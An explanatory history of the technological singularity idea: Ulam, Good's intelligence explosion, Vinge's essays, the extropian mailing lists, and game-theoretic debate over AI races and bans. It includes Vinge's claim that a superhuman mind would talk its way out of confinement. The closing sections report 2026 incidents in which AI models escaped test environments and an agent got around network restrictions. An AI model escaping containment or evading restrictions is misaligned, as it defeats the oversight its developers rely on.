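# Early writing on the technological singularity and its spread through transhumanist mailing lists

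## What is the technological singularity, and who were the transhumanists?

The technological singularity is the change that some writers expect once people create minds more intelligent than their own. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He compared the change with the rise of human life on Earth.

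Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, means a mind that far exceeds the best human minds. Vinge thought it might arise in four ways: a computer might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, a large network might do so together with its users, a person working through a close enough computer interface might count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Raising human intelligence in such ways, instead of building a separate machine mind, is called intelligence amplification. Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind different in kind. He thought most speculation dealt with the weak sort.

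### Three claims in one word

People often used the word "singularity" to mean that superhuman intelligence will come, that change will then be very fast, and that nobody living beforehand can foresee the result. These three claims support one another, but someone can accept one and doubt the rest.

The usual reason for expecting speed is a feedback loop. If people can build a mind that is better than they are at designing minds, that mind can design an even better one. The statistician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The loop might run slowly, though. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from more than a dozen readers. One of them, the philosopher Max More, treated speed as a separate assumption that needed its own defense. He stated a strong form of that assumption, in which everything changes "within hours or days or, at most,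 a few weeks". Vinge replied that he expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer. People in these debates came to call the fast version a hard takeoff and the slow version, which leaves time to adapt, a soft takeoff.

Fast change could also come without a superhuman mind. Vinge allowed for this case in his 1993 essay and thought it would produce a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He did not count that as the singularity, because he saw the superhuman mind as its essence.

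The argument about foresight is that predicting a mind's choices takes a mind at least as good. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined these debates as a teenager and later founded an institute around them. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he argued that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you must play at Deep Blue's level. The essay sorted singularity talk into three "logically distinct" schools, which partly overlap with the three claims here.

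In 1998, Vinge defined the singularity by two claims. The first was that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and the second was that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He considered a near-vertical rise in progress a plausible side effect rather than part of the definition. He also noticed that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, whereas Hanson's commentators most often attacked the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

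### Where the metaphor comes from

In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point where a description stops working. For example, let x be today's date in years and T some future date. The function 1/(T − x) rises from 0.1 ten years before T to 1 a year before T and 10 about five weeks before T. At T itself, the function has no value because the formula divides by zero. Similarly, general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite density at the center of a black hole. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory breaks down there and that they need a better one.

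In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, but Ulam did not explain whether either man meant the term that strictly.

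Vinge took his image from physics. In his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, excerpted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* entry *Singularity*, he compared the coming change to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole and called it just as impenetrable. Ten years later he called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". So he meant that forecasting would fail. Some of his readers spoke of a "prediction horizon", a date beyond which present-day people cannot usefully say anything about the future, and he accepted this as part of his meaning.

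Vinge said several times in his 1998 replies that he did not mean anything becomes infinite, and he conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. He rather liked "the transcendence" as a substitute, except that it sounded religious. The misreading was easy to make. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, includes an answer saying that important events in history seem to crowd together as the present approaches, and that a curve like 1/(T − x) fits them better than an exponential does. An exponential curve keeps getting steeper but has a finite value on every date, while 1/(T − x) grows without limit as x approaches the date T. The same answer acknowledges that the crowding may be an illusion caused by how people select events from the recent past.

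### The transhumanists

Many of the people who took up Vinge's idea in the 1990s were transhumanists. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, especially aging, death and the limits of the brain. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traced it to the Enlightenment's confidence in science and reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote this history as an insider, having co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make the movement more academic in manner and to rid it of a reputation for "cultishness". He reported that some transhumanists thought the singularity likely, while others expected no sudden or dramatic change from artificial intelligence.

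The extropians were the best-organized transhumanists of the early 1990s. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and later the Extropy Institute. They meant "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics, and More defined it as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and several other good things. He set out five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order gave the movement a libertarian leaning, and More later replaced that principle with "open society".

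Two hypothetical technologies came up constantly in their discussions. One was uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. In the version Bostrom describes, a machine scans a brain in fine detail, software reconstructs the network of neurons from the scan, and a powerful computer runs the network, so that the person's memory and personality continue as a program. Hibbert and colleagues also describe a gradual version, in which tiny computers replace the neurons one by one while the person stays conscious. Transhumanists disagreed, and still disagree, about whether the original person survives either procedure.

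Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that build objects molecule by molecule. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) argued that such machines were feasible and explored what they could do. Enthusiasts expected them to cure disease, make almost anything cheaply, and supply the scanners and computers that uploading would need. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that the general-purpose assemblers in Drexler's scheme were impossible.

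Moore's law, by contrast, described something that was already happening. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was growing exponentially. In the popular version, computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years. That range matters for forecasts, because over thirty years computing power would grow about 33,000-fold if it doubled every two years and about a million-fold if it doubled every eighteen months.

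### How an email list worked

The extropians held conferences and printed a magazine, but Bostrom thought their email list was perhaps the most important thing they ran. When a subscriber writes to an email list's address, a computer sends a copy to all the other subscribers. In *Network News Transfer Protocol*, Kantor and Lapsley (1986) considered this wasteful for lists of more than a dozen or so people, because every subscriber needed a separate copy, but lists grew far larger anyway.

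To join a list, a newcomer usually sent a message to a separate address, by convention the list's name followed by "-request". *Netiquette Guidelines* (Hambridge, 1995), a guide to manners for new internet users, advised them to read a list for a month or two before posting. It also warned that nobody, not even a system administrator, could recall a message once it was sent.

The Extropians list sent each new subscriber a welcome message, which its manager posted to the whole list in October 1996. According to McFadzean (1996), in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, replies went to the whole list by default, so disagreements were public unless someone typed in an individual's address. Subscribers were to quote only a line or two of the post they were answering, and could mark their subject with a prefix such as PHIL: or SCI:. The message described them as sharing an interest in overcoming human limits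 through science, technology and reason. It also said that the list was no place for debating the basics, and that arguments for socialized medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, would probably be refuted and then ignored.

A thread consists of a post and its replies, which readers could follow by their shared subject line. Mail programs add "Re:" to the subject line of a reply, so the "Re:" in the title of McFadzean's post shows that the welcome message was a reply in a thread called "Snipe Snipe Snipe".

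A busy mailing list could fill a mailbox. One remedy was the digest, a single long message containing many posts. *Digest Message Format* (Wancho, 1990) dates the practice to the large lists of the mid-1970s and describes the usual layout as a table of contents followed by the posts, with a row of hyphens between them. A typical digest ran to about 15,000 characters. The Extropians list also had a digest.

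The Extropians list once treated its posts as private, according to a 1996 post titled *History/archive of list*, but by July of that year anyone could read an archive on the web. A later post on the discussion site LessWrong, *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, introduced a searchable copy with about 256,000 messages.

Usenet, the other major discussion system of the period, sorted messages into newsgroups by topic. Thousands of servers at universities, companies and internet providers each kept a copy, and readers connected to their local server and chose what to read instead of receiving messages by email. Most newsgroups had no moderator. According to the Big-8 Management Board's *Internet forums*, anyone could come across a newsgroup and post to it, whereas people mostly heard about a mailing list by word of mouth, and its owner could decide who took part.

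A web forum keeps all its messages on one site, which readers visit with a browser. Such forums appeared only in the mid-1990s, as the encyclopedia entry *Discussion Forums* notes, and took Usenet as their model. *W3 Interactive Talk*, from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes an early system from 1994 that grew out of irritation with newsgroups and mailing lists. Its developers complained that readers of these could not see whether a point had been settled, so the same points kept coming back.

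### Chronology, 1958–2001

Most of these dates come from Bostrom and from Vinge's own list of references.

- 1958: Ulam published von Neumann's remark about an "essential singularity".
- 1965: Good published his paper on the "ultraintelligent machine". Moore described the growth in the number of transistors on a chip.
- 1982: Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity", on a scientific panel.
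- 1983: Vinge's column appeared in the January issue of *Omni*. He later called it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.
- 1986: Drexler published *Engines of Creation*.
- 1988: More and Morrow brought out the first issue of *Extropy*. The roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children*, a book about machine intelligence and uploading.
- 1992: More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, by Bostrom's dating; other accounts differ on the year.
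- 1993: Vinge presented "The Coming Technological Singularity" in March. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter.
- 1996: Yudkowsky, then seventeen, put his essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the web.
- 1998: Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Hanson collected the comments on Vinge's idea, and Vinge replied.
- 2000: Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
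- 2001: The institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to design a superhuman AI that would be benevolent.

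## Who described the idea before 1993?

### Ulam's sentence about von Neumann

Ulam's 49-page tribute to von Neumann includes one sentence about their conversation on accelerating technology. The sentence ends a paragraph about what people value. Just before it, Ulam describes von Neumann's worry that civilization might come to care less about abstract science, and quotes him as saying that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". Ulam mentions no date, no intelligent machines, and no cause except progress itself. He writes only that the acceleration "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity.

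It is unclear whether von Neumann or Ulam chose the word "singularity", because Ulam put quotation marks around the remark about the human mind but paraphrased the talk about technology. He also wrote in haste to meet a deadline, as he explained when he sent a draft of the obituary to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957. His covering letter is in the archive file *Ulam Obituary* (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1957). The paraphrasing and the haste make the sentence weak evidence for what von Neumann believed.

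Von Neumann suggested one part of the later argument in a 1948 lecture on automata. He proposed that simple machines can build only simpler machines, but that above some level of complexity a machine might build one more complex than itself. Ulam's sentence does not connect this idea to the singularity.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, expected a break in history that he called an "explosion". In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that it would come as soon as people had a machine good enough to design a better one. He thought it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

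The famous version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It takes up one paragraph, which the blog post *Good 1964*, on flyingpenguin, reprints in full. The argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
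3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good put most of his effort into arguing that people could build the first ultraintelligent machine, which the paragraph takes for granted. Much of the 1965 paper concerns how a brain might represent meaning in groups of neurons. He predicted that the machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading AI systems of 2026 do run on artificial neural networks.

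Three years earlier, Good (1962) had given a cruder argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but that only about a million of those years produced the human part. He concluded that the hard task was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with the infant Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate that machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The argument is suggestive at best, because how long a trait took to evolve need not match how hard it is to engineer.

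The step from "surpasses every human" to "could design even better machines" has a gap, because a machine that is better than people at design may still be unable to design something better than itself. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument, fills this gap. If the machine can design something more intelligent than any machine people can design, and people designed the machine, then it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers adds that each machine must actually use this ability, which a disaster, a ban or unwillingness could prevent.

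Good asserted that the explosion would happen without arguing for it. An endless series of better machines does not guarantee an explosion, because the improvements might shrink. If the first machine scores 1 on some scale and the next ones score 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each beats the last but none reaches 2. Good's paragraph does not rule this out. Thorstad's main complaint in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is that the claim of fast, sustained growth lacks support. Good also assumed that intelligence is one thing that can be compared across people and machines.

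Good was more careful in 1962. He defined "explosive" as far faster than any science had ever developed, and he considered how the process might stall. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Brains above a certain size might be impossible to organize, as some businesses and countries are. Machine intelligence might also have a limit, though he thought this unlikely. In that case, he suggested that "specially bred men and women" might produce the explosion instead. The book's editor added a note that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

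Good also assumed that the machine would be docile. In 1962 he wanted a single machine under United Nations control, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. If America and Russia built one each, he supposed the two machines would hold a summit and decide to merge. By 1965 he was relying on the machine to explain how to control it, which helps only if people can already trust its explanation. Writers who quote the 1965 paragraph, including Chalmers, often stop before the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to explain this. The omission makes Good sound more confident than he was, although he did open the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early.

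*Scientists in silico?* (2017) repeats an old objection by Bertram Bowden, who sold some of Britain's first commercial computers. He quipped that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". This objection applies to a machine that only equals a person, but Good wanted one that surpassed people, and he estimated that the extra cost would be low.

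### Vinge's stories and the problem behind them

According to Chalmers, academics largely ignored Good's paper at the time. Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point "outside of science fiction". Chalmers traces the idea of machines improving machines to "The Last Evolution", a 1932 story by John W. Campbell. Campbell later edited the magazine *Analog*, which published Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" in March 1966.

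The hero of "Bookworm, Run!" is a chimpanzee whose brain is linked directly to a computer. Vinge later recalled that he had tried the obvious next step, a similar story about a human, and that Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Readers can follow an enhanced chimpanzee because it ends up about as clever as they are, but an enhanced human would be cleverer than the author.

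In Vinge's novella "True Names" (1981), hackers meet in a simulated world, and two of them briefly take over so much computing power that they outthink everyone else, an example of intelligence amplification. The story also includes a machine mind that thinks slowly because its hardware is too weak to run it at human speed. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote an afterword. According to the radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity, he expected machines to take over intellectual work, including programming, and to turn spoken wishes into reality. He thought this dangerous because people rarely know exactly what they want.

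Vinge put the argument in general terms on a scientific panel in 1982. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the dictionary entry *Singularity*, he recalled reasoning that things would change very soon after anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence. The "creative impetus" would no longer come from people, he reasoned, so the result would be in some sense unknowable. His *Omni* column of January 1983, about 900 words long, brought the argument to a wide audience. Its argument begins with an unqualified prediction that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own.

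In the *Omni* column, Vinge also complained about what this does to fiction. He wrote hard science fiction, whose authors try to extrapolate from real science and technology. An author who wants starships must assume a long run of technical progress. But the same progress should produce superhuman minds well before an interstellar civilization, and the author can then no longer say what anyone in the story would do. Vinge advised that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible.

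The idea was a loss to Vinge. Yudkowsky's mailing-list post *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) quotes him admitting that he had "wanted interstellar empires" and had run into the "inescapable consequences of unbridled optimism". Vinge told Salon (1999) that in the early 1960s it was easy to have ideas that stayed twenty or thirty years ahead of events. For his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, he went back to a setting in which computers had never become sentient.

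However, Vinge gave too much weight to the difficulty novelists have in writing about superhuman minds. A novel needs characters whose motives readers can follow for several hundred pages, but a useful forecast might need only one or two true statements about what those minds would do.

Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the problem by never showing the event. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) describes how the characters spend the crucial years inside "bobbles", devices that cut them off from time, and come out to find that the rest of humanity has vanished. They reconstruct the last years of civilization and learn that innovations that once took years were taking months and then days, until the record stops. They call what happened the Singularity. In an afterword dated 1985, Vinge predicted that the real one would come within his readers' lifetimes.

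### The sentence in 1983 and 1987

Vinge reused the central sentence of the *Omni* column in his commentary for *True Names and Other Dangers*, a 1987 collection of his stories. Both versions begin "When this happens, human history will have reached a kind of singularity". The 1983 version compares the singularity to a black hole and concludes that the world will pass "far beyond our understanding". The 1987 version drops the comparison and the word "far". Yudkowsky quotes it as calling the singularity "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

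The later wording is more precise about what fails. Extrapolation means carrying a trend forward, and it breaks down when whatever produced the trend changes. Some other method might still work after that point, and "new models must be applied" seems to suggest looking for one. But the sentence ends with the world passing beyond human understanding, which makes it hard to see who would apply the models. Vinge had been blunter in *Marooned in Realtime*, where the same phrase about extrapolation and new models comes with a second sentence, quoted by Brand, that places the new models "beyond our intelligence".

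### What Drexler and Moravec supplied

Vinge had a claim about minds but little engineering to support it until Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) gave him an account of how far technology could go before it met physical limits. Drexler also expected superhuman intelligence in the near future and thought it threatened the human status quo, but he believed that people could confine it and use its results safely. Vinge called the book's insight into technical progress "spectacular" but rejected the idea that such confinement would work.

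Drexler's readers could also conclude that manufacturing would cause the turning point, with no superhuman mind needed to start it. According to Brand, nanotechnology enthusiasts expected it to be the "assembler breakthrough", the first tiny machines able to copy themselves.

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) estimated when computers would match the brain's computing power. Nothing in Good's argument fixes when people will build the first machine that could start his loop. Moravec plotted the growth of computing power over several decades and projected when it would reach his estimate of how much computing a brain does. Vinge took both the curve and the estimate from him, and based his own thirty-year forecast largely on hardware trends. The method works only if software does not lag far behind hardware. Moravec also argued that people might need intelligent machines, despite their danger,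 to protect them from other dangers, which is close to Good's opening line of 1965.

### What Vinge changed

Most parts of the idea were in print by 1988, and Vinge's main contribution was to decide which of them mattered. According to Ulam, von Neumann spoke of progress in general. Vinge said in the 2001 interview that this was much like his own view, except that he saw the fundamental reason for the singularity as technology that "creates something that is smarter than human".

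In Vinge's account, superhuman intelligence causes the break, so forecasters fail for a reason that does not depend on the speed of change. His version is also easier to test than von Neumann's, because a world without superhuman minds has plainly not reached it, while nobody can say how much acceleration would count as von Neumann's singularity. Vinge found some support in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), in which the biologist Gunther Stent predicted that progress would end. As Vinge points out, Stent allowed that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his forecast.

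Good had already centered his account on a superhuman machine, and had written that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). But he pictured the machine as an oracle that people would own and consult. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

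It is uncertain how much Good or Ulam influenced Vinge. He remembered hearing about one of Good's ethical ideas in the 1960s. But he said he looked for precursors while preparing the 1993 essay, so he may not have drawn on Ulam's sentence when he first used the phrase in 1982.

Other writers did not always keep his distinction. *Analog* published Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction" in April 1989. In it, a character credits the idea to Vinge and describes it as a time when technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". The excerpt in the dictionary entry *Singularity* does not mention superhuman intelligence.

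## Why did Vinge think superhuman intelligence could not be prevented?

In the 1993 essay, Vinge conceded that superhuman intelligence might be technically impossible. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he wrote. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

That sentence is conditional. It rules out a political decision to stop but leaves open whether anyone can build such a mind. Vinge kept to this position. In his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he considered it the most likely future that did not begin with a catastrophe.

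### The argument in steps

Vinge did not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People could reach superhuman intelligence by any of the four routes already described: AI, networks, human-computer interfaces or biology.
2. The computer hardware that these routes need has improved steadily for decades and will go on improving.
3. Unless some technical obstacle blocks all four routes, people will therefore have the means fairly soon (he expected between 2005 and 2030).
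4. Every advance in automation gives its owner a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or "even artistic".
5. The advantage is so attractive that a law or custom against an advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first.
6. If superhuman intelligence is possible, then, someone will create it.

Vinge took the existence of four routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason for confidence. How much this adds depends on whether the routes can fail independently. With an illustrative 30 percent chance of success for each route, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76 percent if the four are independent, but only 30 percent if they all succeed or fail together.

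In 1993 Vinge wrote that the first three routes depended largely on better hardware. In his 2003 annotations to the essay, published in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly, so a halt in hardware progress would hurt all four. The routes are more independent of one another in software. A person linked to a computer already has a working mind, so that route might succeed even if nobody ever learned to program a mind.

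### What might make it impossible

Vinge mentioned two well-known critics of the idea that machines could have minds. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued in 1989 that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computer program can do. The philosopher John Searle had argued in 1980 that programs manipulate symbols without understanding them. Searle imagined himself in a room, following written rules for arranging Chinese characters. He followed them so well that people outside took him for a Chinese speaker, although he understood no Chinese.

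Searle's objection is a weaker challenge to Vinge's prediction than Vinge allowed. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so even if Searle is right, a machine might design better machines without understanding anything. Penrose's objection would limit what machines can do, but it doesn't obviously apply to people with improved brains, whom Vinge also listed as a possible source of superhuman intelligence.

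Another possible obstacle was that brains might be far more powerful than they looked. In August 1992 the computer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

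If hardware kept improving, even a gap that large would only delay the singularity. A ten-billion-fold gap is about 33 doublings, which would take about 50 years at one doubling every eighteen months, or 66 years at one every two years. For the singularity never to happen, Vinge also had to assume that hardware would stop improving. He thought this could happen if chips became so complex that people could no longer design them unaided and had no machines clever enough to help. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, leaving "some _very_ powerful hardware" but no runaway growth in intelligence.

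By 1998 Vinge had come to think that software was the more likely barrier. Max More had doubted that superintelligence would follow easily from human-level AI, and Vinge replied by imagining an essayist in 2050 explaining why even human-level machines had obviously been impossible. The essayist cites "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only in proportion to the logarithm of its hardware's power.

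Under this rule, exponential progress in hardware yields only linear progress in software. Raising hardware power from one thousand to one million doubles E. Doubling E again requires a hardware power of one trillion, which would take about forty more years if hardware power doubles every two years. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he called his wording "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure effectiveness.

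In the 2003 annotations, though, Vinge called the underlying worry the strongest argument against the singularity, and said that his original essay had missed it. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he explained how bad software might also stop hardware progress. In this scenario, large software projects fail so spectacularly that customers stop asking for faster machines, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends before hardware reaches a physical limit. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams". The steady hardware growth in his second premise therefore depended on software good enough to make faster chips worth buying.

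Vinge said that if people kept building large systems by conventional, deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Today's leading AI systems are fairly close to the biological approach, since developers train their neural networks on data instead of writing out their behavior line by line.

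### Does a ban only help the competition?

The rest of the argument depends on the competition premise. Vinge knew of fictional bans, such as the law in Frank Herbert's *Dune* against building "a machine in the form of the mind of man", but he thought real bans would only ensure that someone who ignored them built superhuman intelligence first. Versions of this argument are still common. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post that disputes it, describes the usual claim that the United States and China would both prefer that neither builds superhuman AI, but that each prefers to build it regardless of what the other does.

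A small table shows how that can be true. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

Illustration 1: building always pays

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. A should therefore build in either case, and so should B. They end up with 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

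Now suppose building is dangerous for the builder too. The danger lowers the lone builder's payoff to 3, and avoiding it raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 4.

Illustration 2: restraint is also stable

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by holding back if B does too, but it should still build if B builds. Mutual restraint and mutual building can both last, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

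The governments Vinge describes as "in deadly fear" all fear the superhuman mind itself. He also believed that people could not safely confine such a mind, that it would be nobody's tool, and that it might wipe out the human race. A government that agreed with him would see little advantage in building one first, so its payoffs would look more like those in the second table. In this case, Vinge's views about the danger undercut his claim about competition. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues similarly that going fast in the present race is not clearly good "even selfishly".

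However, a state that fears losing control of a superintelligence may still build one if it also fears that a rival will. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so building looks like the smaller risk. The example treats China's choice as fixed, though. If American restraint brought the Chinese risk below 10 percent, holding back would look like the smaller risk.

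That is why Katzke and Futerman emphasize verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is keeping its word. They think the second table, which they call a trust dilemma, is closer to the truth, because a race could provoke a preemptive attack, end in loss of control, or concentrate so much power at home that it destroys the democracy it was meant to protect. They also expect cheating to be hard to hide, since a superintelligence project would currently need enormous data centers. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use much less computing.

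Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modeled how afraid states would have to be. Two states each choose to race, with a 15 percent risk of disaster if they win, or to pause for maximum safety. The model counts a safe win as 1 and measures the cost of disaster on the same scale. Take two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all contest and little uncertainty about what success requires. Their formulas then give these results:

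- If disaster costs less than about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

A government in deadly fear of extinction would presumably put the cost well above 8.9. But a state that "pauses" in this model stays in the contest, developing more slowly and safely, and one of the two states still wins. The model therefore supports careful over reckless development, but gives little reason to think states would give up superhuman intelligence for good. Roussel and colleagues also expect adding more states to make restraint harder. If ten independent builders each had a 90 percent probability of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so is about 35 percent.

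I think the tables also miss the best part of Vinge's argument.

Vinge wrote about "every advance in automation", and people can make the next small improvement without deciding to build a superhuman mind. Each earlier step may have the payoffs in the first table even if the last step has those in the second. A ban must therefore stop a series of profitable steps before the dangerous one, and governments would have to agree on where to stop.

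### Attempts at restraint in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. According to Roussel and colleagues, a critic at the American Enterprise Institute replied that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence soon afterwards, with more than $53 billion in investment. Vinge's premise predicts this response, but it is weak evidence about bans because the statement was not binding.

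Companies that stopped voluntarily are harder to reconcile with the premise. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cited early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

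OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after an AI agent got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported this second pause in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI again pauses frontier model training"). It also reported that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had suspended nonessential training after similar escapes. According to the newspaper, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a moderate slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly supported the call.

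If every advance were as compelling as Vinge said, a company in a close race should not have given up even a few weeks. A defender of his view could answer that the delay mattered little, since OpenAI kept selling its existing products and planned a new training run to replace the one it had abandoned. The pauses show that fear can briefly slow a competitor, but Vinge had in mind governments trying to stop for good, which is much harder.

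### Could people still steer it?

Vinge doubted that people could control superhuman minds instead of preventing them. He thought a much faster mind would eventually talk its way out of confinement, and that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than its unrestricted competitors.

Vinge had higher hopes for intelligence amplification. He thought it was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems, and it would let people take part in the change. It was also already under way. He claimed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

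Vinge wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and software to take guidance from its users as well as give it. He proposed treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool, and thought the internet might bring on the singularity first. He noted that a direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. He suggested pursuing much faster links through experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes.

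Vinge had hoped that this list would include some clearly safer approaches, but admitted that it did not. One early reader pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People also have aggression that evolved over millions of years, so a machine designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human. In 2005 Vinge credited this worry to his friend Mike Gannis, who joked that the only person he would trust to become a god first was himself.

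By then Vinge had two partial remedies. Nobody could ban secret military research, so he wanted much more public research alongside it, with as many people as possible sharing the benefits. He also thought amplification might help researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached, even if it did not slow those events down.

All of this assumes that people can influence something they cannot prevent. Vinge compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions". An event can be certain even if people can still affect its form. But his competition premise limits how much freedom they have. He argued against built-in rules on the grounds that rivals will always choose the more powerful machine over the safer one. If so, they should also abandon a safer route whenever it is slower, and people can influence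 the outcome only where the safer choice is also competitive. Some kinds of amplification may meet that condition, since Vinge observed that companies were already spending heavily on portable computer interfaces for ordinary commercial reasons.

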